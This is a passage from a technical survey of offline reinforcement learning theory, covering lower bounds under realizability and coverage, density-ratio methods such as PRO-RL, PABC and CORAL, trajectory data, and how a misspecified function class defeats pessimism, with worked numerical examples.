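where the factor 1/2 is the share of data from intermediate states. But the corrected loss compares $f_1$ only with the predictors in $F$. The average backup over the intermediate states is $\tfrac14(4.5)+\tfrac34(1.5) = 2.25$, exactly the value that $f_1$ already predicts. Since $f_2$ predicts 4.5 there, it fits the targets worse than $f_1$ does. The corrected loss of $f_1$ is zero, and both functions stay in the version space.

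Action 1 is worth 3.04 under both functions, while action 2 is worth either 2.03 or 4.05. The pessimistic score of action 2 is therefore 2.03, and the algorithm takes action 1. It earns 3.04 instead of the optimal 4.05.

In family 1, the backup of $f_2$ is 2.25 at planted states and 6.75 at unplanted ones, and the average is 4.5, the value $f_2$ predicts. Both functions again remain in the version space, and the algorithm again takes action 1, which is now the right choice. An optimistic algorithm, which scores each action by its highest value in the version space, would take action 2 in both families.

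| Rule | Action | Score | Return in family 1 | Return in family 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Optimistic | 2 | 4.05 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

Each rule loses 1.01 in one of the families, so pessimism does not avoid the lower bound on the worst-case loss. However, the pessimistic score equals the actual return in both families, while the optimistic score is twice the actual return in family 1. The pessimistic algorithm loses some value because the problem is hard, but it doesn't overestimate its return, because the true Q-function is always in the version space and the minimum over that space cannot exceed the true value.

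This agrees with Jiang and Xie's theorem separating valid lower bounds from tight ones. All-policy realizability makes action 2's score a valid lower bound. Coverage also holds, but completeness fails for the policy that takes action 2, and that policy's score is 2.03 below its true value in family 2. Even unlimited data would not close this gap, because it comes from the algorithm's use of $F$ in the second regression. With a finite number of states, a different algorithm could eventually identify the family from states that appear more than once.

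### Completeness without every policy's Q-function

Foster and colleagues assume all-policy realizability but do not assume completeness. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) does roughly the opposite. Its function class has four members, contains $Q^*$ and satisfies Bellman completeness, and the data cover the optimal policy with $C_{\pi^*}\le 2$, yet these conditions are insufficient for sample-efficient learning. For data made of separate tuples, the basic lower bound is of order $\min\{\sqrt S,\,1/\Delta^2\}$, where $\Delta$ measures the gap in value between actions. Further versions add a dependence on the target accuracy and allow trajectory data.

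The result is consistent with the guarantee for Bellman-consistent pessimism, because that guarantee assumes all-policy realizability. Here $F$ is guaranteed to contain $Q^*$ but not the value functions of other policies, so the lower bounds for those policies may be invalid, and data that cover only the optimal policy cannot correct them. The result is also consistent with Golowich and Moitra's positive result, which relied on a linear class, because the four-function class here is not linear.

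The bound contains a minimum, so it is weak when the gap $\Delta$ is large. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, $1/\Delta^2$ is only 100, regardless of the number of states $S$. By contrast, the gap between the two actions in Foster and colleagues' problem stays constant while their bound grows with $S$.

### Data generated by policies

The data in Foster and colleagues' first theorem include unreachable states. A natural objection is that real records come from somebody's decisions, so they should not contain such states. The second theorem partly addresses this objection by using a mixture of the data distributions that policies produce at particular time steps. It keeps all-policy realizability with two functions.

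The second construction stacks $L$ layers of intermediate states, because making unplanted states reachable without them would also let policies reach Z, and the data would then have to include Z's reward. Action 2 leads to layer $l$ with probability proportional to $2^{-l}$. Unplanted states lead to the planted states of the next layer, except in the last layer, where they lead to Z. Policies therefore reach Z with probability of order $2^{-L}$, so the data can satisfy the coverage condition while almost never showing Z's reward. Without that reward, the last layer is as hard to evaluate as the original problem, and the uncertainty passes back through the earlier layers.

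All the states are reachable now, but the data contain many that a policy rarely visits at the relevant time. Foster and colleagues call this weak over-coverage. For any allowed density ratio $C\ge 64$, the number of samples required is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}.$$

This rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in both $C$ and the horizon, but the bound is weaker for moderate problems. At $C = 64$ the middle term is 4, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the last term is about 1,000. The bound becomes severe only when both the density ratio and the horizon are fairly large.

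In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) note that the data in this construction come only from the first two steps of an episode. Because of discounting, those steps are enough to cover every policy, but real records would usually include later steps too. Jia and colleagues ask whether evaluation remains hard when a single policy generates the data at every step.

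### Merging states that look alike

Jia and colleagues identify what determines how hard it is to evaluate a fixed policy $\pi$ when $F$ is known only to contain $Q^\pi$. If two states have the same values under every function in $F$, and each appears at most once in the data, the learner has no basis for treating them differently, so in the worst case it can do no better than merge them.

Merging produces a new process whose states are groups of the original ones. For a deterministic policy, the probability of moving from group $k$ to group $k'$ is an average over the data:

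$$\bar P(k'\mid k) = \frac{\sum_{s\in k}\mu(s,\pi(s))\,P(k'\mid s,\pi(s))}{\sum_{s\in k}\mu(s,\pi(s))}.$$

The aggregated concentrability coefficient $\bar C$ compares how often the policy visits groups in this merged process with how often the data contain them. It excludes sets of groups that the policy visits with probability below the target error $\varepsilon$. Jia and colleagues prove that some problems require at least $\bar C/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, even though the function class has only two members and the ordinary coefficient $C_\pi$ is much smaller than $\bar C$.

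Foster and colleagues' first problem fits this description. Both functions are constant over the intermediate states, so they form one group. In the merged process, that group leads to Z with probability 3/8, but in the real process the policy that takes action 2 never reaches Z. The data contain no records from Z, so $\bar C$ is infinite, while $C_\pi$ is at most 16.

Jia and colleagues then give an example in which one policy generates all the data. Each of the $H$ steps has three states, called Far, Near and Out here. Action 1 leads from Far to Near and from Near to Out, and an episode that reaches Out stays there. Half of all episodes start in Out, and nearly all the others start in Far. The functions in $F$ do not distinguish Far from Near.

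The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so it is in Out from the third step onwards. The policy that generated the data takes action 1 with probability only $1/H^2$. Under its usual action 2, about half of the episodes in Far stay in Far at the next step, and the same is true of Near. The records from the merged group therefore come mostly from Far, where action 1 leads back into the group. As a result, the evaluated policy appears to stay in the group for a long time in the merged process, remaining there with probability at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ at each step. Meanwhile, the group's share of the data halves at every step.

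With $H = 50$, the evaluated policy still has about a 2.5% probability of being in the merged group at the end, while the corresponding probability in the data is at most $2^{-50}$, so the ratio is more than $10^{13}$. The ordinary coefficient is of order $H^3$, or 125,000 before constants, because the real policy left the group long before. Evaluating a policy can therefore take $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples (exponential in $H$), even when the data come from a single policy and there are only two actions.

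The same coefficient also gives an upper bound. An adapted version of BVFT estimates the policy's return to within order $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\bar C H^6\log(|F|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ samples. The lower bound scales with $1/\varepsilon$ and the upper bound with $1/\varepsilon^4$, so the dependence on accuracy remains unsettled. $\bar C$ is not always larger than the ordinary coefficient, since it equals 1 if all states at each step fall into one group.

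### Do whole trajectories help?

Splitting trajectories into separate tuples discards information about what happened before and after each decision. In the example with Far and Near, a learner with whole trajectories could see that episodes where the recorded policy took action 1 twice in a row always end up in Out, which no single record reveals. Foster and colleagues had left open whether trajectories make learning tractable in general.

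Jia and colleagues prove that having trajectories instead of separate tuples does not remove this difficulty for policy evaluation. Their proof turns any hard problem with separate tuples into a hard problem with trajectories by replacing each step with $K$ copies. In every copy except the last, action 1 leaves the state unchanged, and action 2 replaces it with a random state drawn from the original data distribution for that step. The policy that generates the data chooses between these two actions with equal probability. In the last copy, it acts as it did in the original problem, and the process moves on to the next step.

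The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so it passes through the extra copies with no effect on its return. But the recorded policy almost always takes action 2 at least once before the last copy, which erases any connection with the previous step. With $K = 21$, a connection remains about one time in a million. The trajectories therefore contain hardly any more information than separate tuples, while the density ratio at most doubles. The longer problem still requires a number of trajectories exponential in $H$, although the target error in this version of the theorem is smaller by a factor of $16H$.

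That theorem assumes only that $F$ contains the Q-function of the policy being evaluated. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, reach the opposite conclusion for finding a good policy when every policy's Q-function is linear in $d$ known features. If the data consist of whole trajectories from one policy and the density ratio is at most $C$ for all policies, then on the order of

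$$\frac{C^4H^7d^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories are enough, up to logarithms, however many states there are.

Their method skips states where the choice of action hardly affects the value. Without these states, a process with linear Q-functions for all policies behaves like a linear MDP. To skip a state, the learner has to add up the rewards along the way and see where the episode goes next, which is possible with trajectories but not with separate tuples. The intermediate states in Foster and colleagues' first problem are an extreme case, since both actions there have exactly the same effect.

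The bound is polynomial but very large. With $C = d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives $10^{15}$ trajectories before constants and logarithms. Tkachuk and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve such a bound with a reasonable amount of computation. Their theorem also requires the data to cover every policy, so it does not provide the single-policy guarantee that motivates pessimism.

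## When are realizability and coverage of one policy enough?

The lower bounds rule out sample-efficient learning from a correct class of value functions and good coverage alone, so every positive result adds an assumption that the hard problems in those bounds violate. In 2022, Zhan and colleagues proved that data covering one good policy are enough if the learner also has a second function class that contains the policy's density ratio $w^\pi = d^\pi/\mu$, the function whose largest value is $C_\pi$. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, needs neither Bellman completeness nor the Q-functions of other policies. Other results use only value functions but restrict the environment or place stronger requirements on the data.

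### A linear program over occupancies

PRO-RL searches over occupancies instead of Q-functions. Non-negative numbers $d(s,a)$ form the occupancy of some policy exactly when they satisfy the flow equations

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a') \quad\text{for every } s.$$

The left side is the share of time spent in state $s$, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. The average reward is $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)R(s,a) = (1-\gamma)J(\pi)$, which is linear in $d$, so finding the best policy is a linear program. PRO-RL penalises occupancies that differ from the data distribution by subtracting a regulariser from this objective, such as $\frac{\alpha}{2}\mathbb{E}_\mu[(d/\mu)^2]$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

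The next step gives each flow equation a Lagrange multiplier $v(s)$ and writes $w = d/\mu$. The problem becomes to maximise over $w \ge 0$, and minimise over $v$, the function

$$L_\alpha(v,w) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[v(s)] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,(r+\gamma v(s') - v(s))\big] - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(s,a)^2\big].$$

Without the regulariser, the solutions for $v$ and $w$ are the optimal policy's state-value function and an optimal policy's density ratio, respectively. Occupancies are the dual variables of an equivalent linear program over $v$, and $w$ represents them relative to the data.

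PRO-RL replaces the expectations with sample averages and restricts $v$ to a class $V$ and $w$ to a class $W$. The formula is linear in $v(s')$, so one recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate and the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. The learned policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\hat w(s,a)\,\mu(a\mid s)$, where $\mu$ gives the recorded action probabilities. If the learner doesn't know $\mu$, it must instead imitate the reweighted records using a class of candidate policies, which needs further data, but much less than the main step.

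PRO-RL enforces pessimism by limiting the size of the functions in $W$, without computing a lower bound on any policy's value. If none of these functions exceeds $B$, the algorithm considers only occupancies that are at most $B$ times the data distribution, so it cannot count rewards from outside the data toward a policy's value.

The theorem assumes that $V$ and $W$ contain $v_\alpha$ and $w_\alpha$, the solutions of the regularised problem for the chosen $\alpha$. Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, object that $v_\alpha$ satisfies no Bellman equation, which makes the assumption hard to interpret. Zhan and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that, for $\alpha$ below some threshold, $w_\alpha$ is exactly the density ratio of an optimal policy and $v_\alpha$ differs from the optimal values by at most a multiple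 of $\alpha$. But the threshold depends on the unknown environment.

### A counterexample with three states

Zhan and colleagues use a small example to show why they need the regulariser. An episode starts in state A, where action L leads to state B and action R leads to state C. State B gives a reward of 1. State C has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the data never include C. Both actions at A are optimal if the learner knows which action to take at C. A learner with only the data should choose L, because after R it would have to guess which action to take.

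The optimal value is 1 in every state, so let $V$ contain only the constant function 1. Let $W$ contain two functions. The first, $w_1$, corresponds to the occupancy of the policy that takes L, which spends half the time at (A, L) and half at B. The second, $w_2$, corresponds to half the time at (A, R) and half at B, which no policy can achieve because R leads to C. But $v$ gives B and C the same value, so the unregularised objective does not penalise this mismatch. Both functions score 0.5 even with unlimited data, and an algorithm that picks $w_2$ will take R.

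Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, put a quarter of the records at (A, L), half at (A, R) and a quarter at B. They find that adding the regulariser to the same classes makes PRO-RL choose wrongly, because $w_2$ has the smaller mean square (1.5 against 2). They read the theorem as also requiring coverage of C, because the regularised optimum would sometimes take R, so this failure doesn't contradict it.

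The last row below extends their example as an illustration. It caps occupancies at a multiple of the data distribution, which excludes C, and uses the value function of that regularised problem. The calculation uses a two-step horizon without discounting and averages occupancies over the steps.

| Objective | $v$ at A, B, C | Score of $w_1$ | Score of $w_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulariser | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
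| $\alpha = 0.1$, unregularised values | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.425 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, regularised values | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.325 |

With the right $v$, B is worth more than C, so $w_2$ loses value because it assigns weight as if (A, R) led to B. The regulariser therefore works only if the class $V$ contains the regularised problem's value function.

### Where the $1/\varepsilon^6$ comes from

The proof has four steps.

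1. The pair $(v_\alpha, w_\alpha)$ is a saddle point of $L_\alpha$, meaning that neither the maximisation nor the minimisation can improve on it alone. It remains one in any smaller classes that contain it. Realizability of two functions is therefore enough, with no condition on the other members of $V$ and $W$.
2. With high probability, the sample version of $L_\alpha$ is within some $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ of the true one for every pair in the classes, and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The learned $\hat w$ then scores within $2\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ of $w_\alpha$.
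3. The regulariser makes $L_\alpha$ curved in $w$, so similar scores imply similar functions. The mean squared distance between $\hat w$ and $w_\alpha$ under $\mu$ is at most $4\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}/\alpha$. Without the regulariser, $L_\alpha$ is linear in $w$, and functions as different as $w_1$ and $w_2$ can tie.
4. Similar density ratios give similar policies. The loss in average reward is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the square root of that distance.

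The loss against the regularised optimum is therefore of order $\alpha^{-1/2}n^{-1/4}$, which means $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples for a fixed $\alpha$. The regularised optimum itself falls short of the true optimum by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum, $\alpha$ must shrink with $\varepsilon$, and the requirement rises to

$$n \approx \frac{B^6}{\varepsilon^6(1-\gamma)^6},$$

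up to constants and logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the largest possible return. As an illustration, $B = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ give 64 trillion tuples, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that by 64.

The first version of this result requires the data to cover both the optimal policy and the regularised one. Zhan and colleagues then add the constraint $d \le B\mu$ to the linear program, as in the last row of the table, so the data need to cover only the optimal policy. If the data miss the optimal policy, the algorithm competes with the best policy whose $C_\pi$ is at most $B$. This version assumes that the data distribution is the occupancy of some policy, and the functions that $V$ and $W$ must contain depend on the user's choice of $B$.

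They also analyse the unregularised algorithm, which needs only $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and works with the ordinary optimal values and density ratio. But the data must cover every state that any policy can visit, and the optimal policy's visit frequency in each state must be at least a fixed fraction of the data's. The three-state example violates the second condition because the optimal policy that takes L never visits C.

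### Why this does not contradict the lower bounds

In Foster and colleagues' hard problem, the learner does not know which intermediate states are planted. The policy that takes action 2 visits only planted states, so a class guaranteed to contain that policy's density ratio needs a separate function for each possible set of planted states. The log-size of this class is proportional to the number of states, as it is for a complete class, and PRO-RL's bound grows with the log-size. Zhan and colleagues cite the size of the class to explain why the lower bound does not contradict their guarantee.

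A learner given a small $W$ that contained the right ratio could nearly identify the planted states. Density-ratio realizability is therefore a substantial assumption, even though it concerns only one function. In effect, whoever chooses $W$ must already know something about which states a good policy reaches.

The same reasoning applies to the 2026 lower bound in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. The bound uses a problem in which one first action leads to a hidden group of states and the other leads to a second hidden group. The optimal policy's density ratio is 2 on one group and 0 on the other, so a learner that knew the ratio could tell the groups apart, which it cannot do from the Q-functions.

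### Assuming a gap between actions

In concurrent work on the same problem as Zhan and colleagues, Chen and Jiang obtained a sample complexity of $1/\varepsilon^2$ without a regulariser. They assume that $F$ contains $Q^*$, that $W$ contains the optimal policy's density ratio and that the data cover the optimal policy. Their algorithm, PABC, keeps the functions $f$ in $F$ whose Bellman errors, weighted by each $w$ in $W$, average to nearly zero on the data. Of these, it picks the function with the lowest value at the starting state and acts greedily with respect to it. The Bellman errors are not squared, so there is again no double-sampling problem.

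These assumptions are enough to estimate the optimal return but do not guarantee that PABC finds a good policy. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, going left from the start earns a reward of 1, going right earns 0, and the records cover only the left path. $F$ contains $Q^*$ and a function $f$ that wrongly gives going right a value of 1 also. $f$ is consistent with every record and, like $Q^*$, has value 1 at the start. PABC may therefore select $f$, whose greedy policy can break the tie by going right.

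Chen and Jiang rule this out by assuming that, in every state, the value of the best action under $Q^*$ exceeds that of the second best by a gap of at least $\Delta$. PABC discards any candidate function with a smaller gap. To mislead the learner now, $f$ would have to assign the right-hand path a value of at least $1+\Delta$. Its value at the start would then exceed that of $Q^*$, so PABC, which selects the function with the lowest starting value, would choose $Q^*$. In general, a surviving function gains at least $\Delta$ each time it disagrees with the optimal policy along that policy's path, so the selected function can disagree only rarely.

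For $H$ steps and density ratios of at most $C$, PABC needs

$$\frac{8\,C^2H^7\log(2|F||W|H/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\Delta^2}$$

samples. With $C = 2$, $H = 10$, a million functions in each class, $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this comes to about a trillion. Estimating the optimal return alone takes $H^2/\Delta^2$ times fewer, or about 100 million.

The gap assumption is demanding because a single state with two actions of nearly equal value makes $\Delta$ tiny, and with continuous actions there is usually no second-best action. Running PABC also requires knowing $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is unknown, Chen and Jiang try smaller and smaller guesses and test each resulting policy in the environment, so the method is no longer purely offline.

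### Enforcing the flow equations

Rashidinejad and colleagues trace PRO-RL's slow rate to invalid occupancies like the one behind $w_2$. They show that the problem occurs even in bandits, where the only flow equation is $\sum_a w(a)\mu(a) = 1$. For every sample size of at least 2, there is a two-armed bandit in which the unregularised algorithm loses 1/6 with constant probability. Searching only over functions that satisfy the equation restores the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

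In bandits, PRO-RL's regulariser also achieves this rate, because it keeps $\sum_a w(a)\mu(a)$ away from zero. In contextual bandits it fails for every choice of $\alpha$, because a small $\alpha$ leaves some important states with almost no weight and a large one biases the answer.

The remedy is an augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts a squared penalty for violating the flow equations. A correct density ratio incurs no penalty, so the solution stays unbiased. In the three-state example, only $w_2$ is penalized, because it wrongly implies that C is never visited.

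With many steps, however, the penalty depends on the unknown occupancy of the policy that each $w$ produces. To estimate it, the algorithm CORAL needs a helper class that contains a specific function for every $w$ in $W$. It also needs either a class of transition models containing the true one or a second helper class. CORAL achieves $1/\varepsilon^2$ sample complexity with coverage of the optimal policy alone, but these conditions on every $w$ resemble Bellman completeness.

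In *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) independently reached the same rate by limiting the total violation of the flow equations. The size of a violation is the violation times its sign, so their method uses a class of sign functions and assumes a completeness-type condition on that class. When every state has its own parameter, the loss is of order $\sqrt{S}/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$ for $S$ states, which improved on the best result they knew of.

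The second method drops the completeness-type assumption and requires realizable values and density ratios, but it also requires the gap again. It keeps the density ratio above a minimum and needs slightly more than coverage of one optimal policy.

### Combining a density ratio with every Q-function

A-Crab, the algorithm in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, requires $F$ to contain $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy, as Bellman-consistent pessimism does, but replaces completeness with the assumption that a class $W$ contains the comparator's density ratio. The comparator can be any covered policy, and the rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$ without a gap assumption. The bound depends on the average of $d^\pi/\mu$ under $d^\pi$, which can be much smaller than the ratio's maximum, $C_\pi$.

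The table compares these results. According to the 2026 paper on $Q^*$-approximation, Uehara and colleagues' 2023 analysis keeps a regulariser that holds the learned policy close to a reference policy. In every row, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap.

| Result | What the classes must contain | Policies the data must cover | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRO-RL | Values and density ratio of the regularised problem | One, the best within the cap $B$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ |
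| PABC | $Q^*$, with a gap, and the optimal density ratio | One, the optimal policy | $1/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$ |
| CORAL | Optimal values and density ratio, helper functions for every $w$ | One, the optimal policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ozdaglar and colleagues, first method | Optimal density ratio, a suitably complete class of signs | One, the optimal policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ozdaglar and colleagues, second method | Optimal values, with a gap, and density ratio | One, with a slightly stronger condition | $1/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$ |
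| A-Crab | $Q^\pi$ for every candidate, the comparator's density ratio | One, any comparator | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Uehara and colleagues | Regularised $Q^*$ and density ratio | One, the optimal policy | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |

### Estimating $Q^*$ and choosing a policy are separate problems

The 2026 paper also explains why gaps and regularisers keep appearing. Its hard problem is an elaborate version of the three-state example. Two states each have an optimal value of 1. In the first, the records include an action with reward 1. In the second, they include only an action with reward 0, while one of two unrecorded actions has reward 1 and the other has reward −2. The first decision determines which state the learner reaches, and the two choices differ by only $\Delta$ in $Q^*$. Yet a learner that chooses wrongly loses more than 1, because it can't safely collect the second state's value, and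 knowing $Q^*$ almost exactly doesn't help it do so.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* therefore bounds the loss by a sum of two terms. The first measures how accurately the data determine $Q^*$ along the optimal policy's path, and the second measures how hard it is to choose a policy that does well for every $Q^*$ still in the version space.

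PABC selects the lowest function and acts greedily with respect to it, which can handle the second part badly. In the paper's example, the version space contains two functions for a single decision between actions $x$ and $y$. The first gives them values 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. PABC selects the second function, because its highest value is lower, and takes $y$. This loses 1 if the first function is true, whereas taking $x$ would lose at most 0.02.

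The paper's algorithm instead minimises the worst-case shortfall over all environments whose $Q^*$ is in the version space, giving less weight to environments whose optimal policy is poorly covered by the data. When there is a gap, the guarantee depends on its true size $\Delta$, but the user doesn't need to know $\Delta$. The analysis also applies to continuous actions if the value falls steeply enough around the best action.

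Any of these conditions can be combined with either density-ratio realizability or Bellman completeness. So $Q^*$-realizability, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are sufficient when there is a gap, although the lower bound shows that they are insufficient without one. A third option is low Bellman rank, which requires average Bellman errors to have a low-dimensional structure and works only with an unusual form of data and coverage.

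For regularised problems, the paper improves Uehara and colleagues' sample requirement from $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and removes the dependence on the number of actions. However, the new result bounds the loss in regularised return, while the old one bounds the loss in ordinary return. The new bound also has a large multiplier. With the standard regulariser, it is $3(1+4H/\alpha)(1+H^3/\alpha)$, or about 120,000 for $H = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. The multiplier grows like $1/\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ shrinks, so shrinking $\alpha$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$ to approach the ordinary optimum would raise the sample requirement to $1/\varepsilon^6$.

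### Stronger coverage: BVFT

Xie and Jiang's 2021 algorithm BVFT requires only that $F$ contain $Q^*$, without completeness or density ratios. But the data must satisfy pushforward concentrability, which requires $P(s'\mid s,a) \le C\mu(s')$ for every transition, along with similar bounds for starting states and actions. Zhan and colleagues consider this stronger than coverage of all policies, because it also restricts transitions from states that no policy reaches.

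This condition also guarantees coverage in BVFT's merged processes, whose transitions are averages of the real ones. Every real transition puts at most $C\mu(k)$ probability on a group $k$, so an average of transitions does too. So any policy's visits to $k$ in the merged process are at most of order $C\mu(k)$. Foster and colleagues' problem violates the condition because unplanted states lead to Z, where no record starts.

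The condition is hard to meet in large environments with predictable transitions. If an action leads to $s'$ with certainty, then $\mu(s')$ must be at least $1/C$. A process with only deterministic transitions can therefore have at most $C$ different next states in total, whatever the dataset.

### Deterministic transitions

When transitions are deterministic, the naive loss has no variance term. The learner can therefore build its version space from that loss, and the proof for Bellman-consistent pessimism no longer needs completeness. The proof still requires $F$ to contain $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy, but the data need to cover only the comparator policy.

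If all we know about $F$ is that it contains $Q^*$, minimising the Bellman error needs data that cover all policies. In the three-state example, transitions are deterministic, and the two possible Q-functions agree on every recorded pair and give L and R equal values. Data covering all policies would include C and settle the question.

### Whole trajectories

Tkachuk and colleagues proved a guarantee for data consisting of whole trajectories. It assumes that every policy has an approximately linear Q-function instead of assuming completeness, but it still requires the data to cover all policies. The guarantee holds even if the policy that collected the data is unknown.

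*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends the approach to estimate a given policy's return, again assuming linear Q-functions for all policies. Jia and colleagues' lower bound for trajectories does not contradict this result, because it assumes realizability only for the evaluated policy.

The 2025 paper also improves the dependence on the coverage coefficient $C$. Both analyses bound the average uncertainty $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]$ under the evaluated policy $\pi$ using its size under the data distribution $\mu$. Changing the distribution from $\pi$ to $\mu$ directly gives the bound $C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]$. The newer proof first applies $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[u^2]}$ and then changes the distribution, which gives $\sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u^2]}$. At $C = 100$, the coverage factor in the error bound is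 therefore 10 instead of 100.

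## How does a wrong function class defeat pessimism?

A pessimistic algorithm computes a lower bound on each policy's value from the functions in $F$, then chooses the policy with the highest bound. If $F$ lacks the true value functions, a bound can be far above a policy's true value, so the algorithm can choose a bad policy even when the data cover a good one perfectly. More data doesn't fix this and can make the choice worse.

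### A one-step example

Suppose a doctor can give a patient $x = 1$ or $x = 2$ tablets. $F$ contains the functions $\theta x$, so it can only represent rewards proportional to the dose. The true expected reward is 0.5 for one tablet and 0 for two, because two are toxic. The dataset has 10,000 records of one tablet, with an average reward of exactly 0.5, and no records of two.

Least squares gives $\theta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$, PEVI's penalty is about $x/\sqrt{10{,}000}$.

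| Tablets | Records | True reward | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The pessimistic rule gives two tablets and loses 0.5, as the greedy rule would. The usual warning signs are absent, since the comparator, one tablet, has a concentrability coefficient of 1 and the fitted function has no error on the data. With a hundred times as many records, the penalties would fall to 0.001 and 0.002, but the estimate for two tablets would still be wrong by 1.

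A larger $\beta$ doesn't help either. The lower bound is $x(0.5 - 0.01\beta)$, so two tablets score twice as high as one for any $\beta$ below 50. At $\beta = 50$, the penalty for two tablets equals the error of 1, but both lower bounds are 0, so the rule doesn't favor either dose.

An algorithm that estimated each action separately would have made the right choice. With no records of two tablets, it could only place their value between 0 and 1, so its lower bound for them would be 0.

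Jin and colleagues' decomposition of the loss shows where the damage occurs. The difference between the true reward and the penalised estimate is $\iota = 0.01$ for one tablet and $\iota = -0.98$ for two. The three terms of the loss are then

$$\underbrace{0.98}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{(0.49 - 0.98)}_{\text{optimisation error}} = 0.5.$$

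Coverage of the comparator keeps the second term small, but the harmful error is in the first term, which concerns the policy the algorithm selects. PEVI's theorem removes that term by assuming the penalties form a valid uncertainty quantifier. That assumption fails here because the error at two tablets is 1 and the penalty is 0.02.

### Why the Bellman-consistent guarantee still holds

Xie and colleagues' theorem for Bellman-consistent pessimism allows $F$ to be misspecified, so it applies to the tablets. With only one decision, $T^\pi f$ is simply the reward function. The completeness error is 0, because $\theta = 0.5$ matches the rewards on the data. The realizability error is

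$$\varepsilon_F = \min_\theta \max\big\{(\theta - 0.5)^2,\; (2\theta - 0)^2\big\} = \tfrac19,$$

which the function with $\theta = 1/6$ attains. The maximum covers both actions because one candidate policy gives two tablets. If the definition used only the data distribution, $\varepsilon_F$ would be 0, and the theorem would falsely promise a loss that vanishes with more data. As stated, it allows a loss of a constant times $\sqrt{1/9} = 1/3$ however many records there are, which is consistent with the actual loss of 0.5.

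The version-space algorithm itself can still give two tablets. Suppose $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, giving 51 functions, and $\delta = 0.05$. Each function's corrected loss is $(\theta - 0.5)^2$. With 10,000 records, the theorem's threshold for a well-specified class is about 0.106, so the version space contains every $\theta$ from 0.18 to 0.5. The lower bounds are 0.18 for one tablet and 0.36 for two. With a million records, they rise to 0.47 and 0.94.

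The threshold for a misspecified class adds $39\,\varepsilon_F$, or about 4.3. Every function in $F$ then passes, including $\theta = 0$, so both actions have a lower bound of 0. These bounds are valid but too loose to separate the best action from the worthless one. Here $\varepsilon_F$ also depends on the reward of an action that nobody has tried.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes offline learning under misspecification as poorly understood and says that existing guarantees assume exact realizability. The second claim is too strong, since Xie and colleagues' bound includes an explicit misspecification term. But that term can be as large as the loss the theorem is supposed to rule out.

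### Uncertainty within the class and doubt about the class

PEVI's penalty measures how much the functions in $F$ that fit the data differ from one another. In the example they hardly differ, because any function $\theta x$ that gives one tablet a value of 0.5 gives two tablets a value of 1. The penalty therefore accounts for uncertainty about which function in $F$ is right, but not for the possibility that none of them is.

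Suppose the data stay the same, but $F$ contains all functions $a + \theta x$ with values between 0 and 1. This class includes the true rewards, with $a = 1$ and $\theta = -0.5$. Functions that fit the records can now give two tablets any value from 0 to 1, so the lower bound for two falls to 0 and pessimism correctly chooses one tablet. The smaller class had narrower intervals only because it excluded the true reward function.

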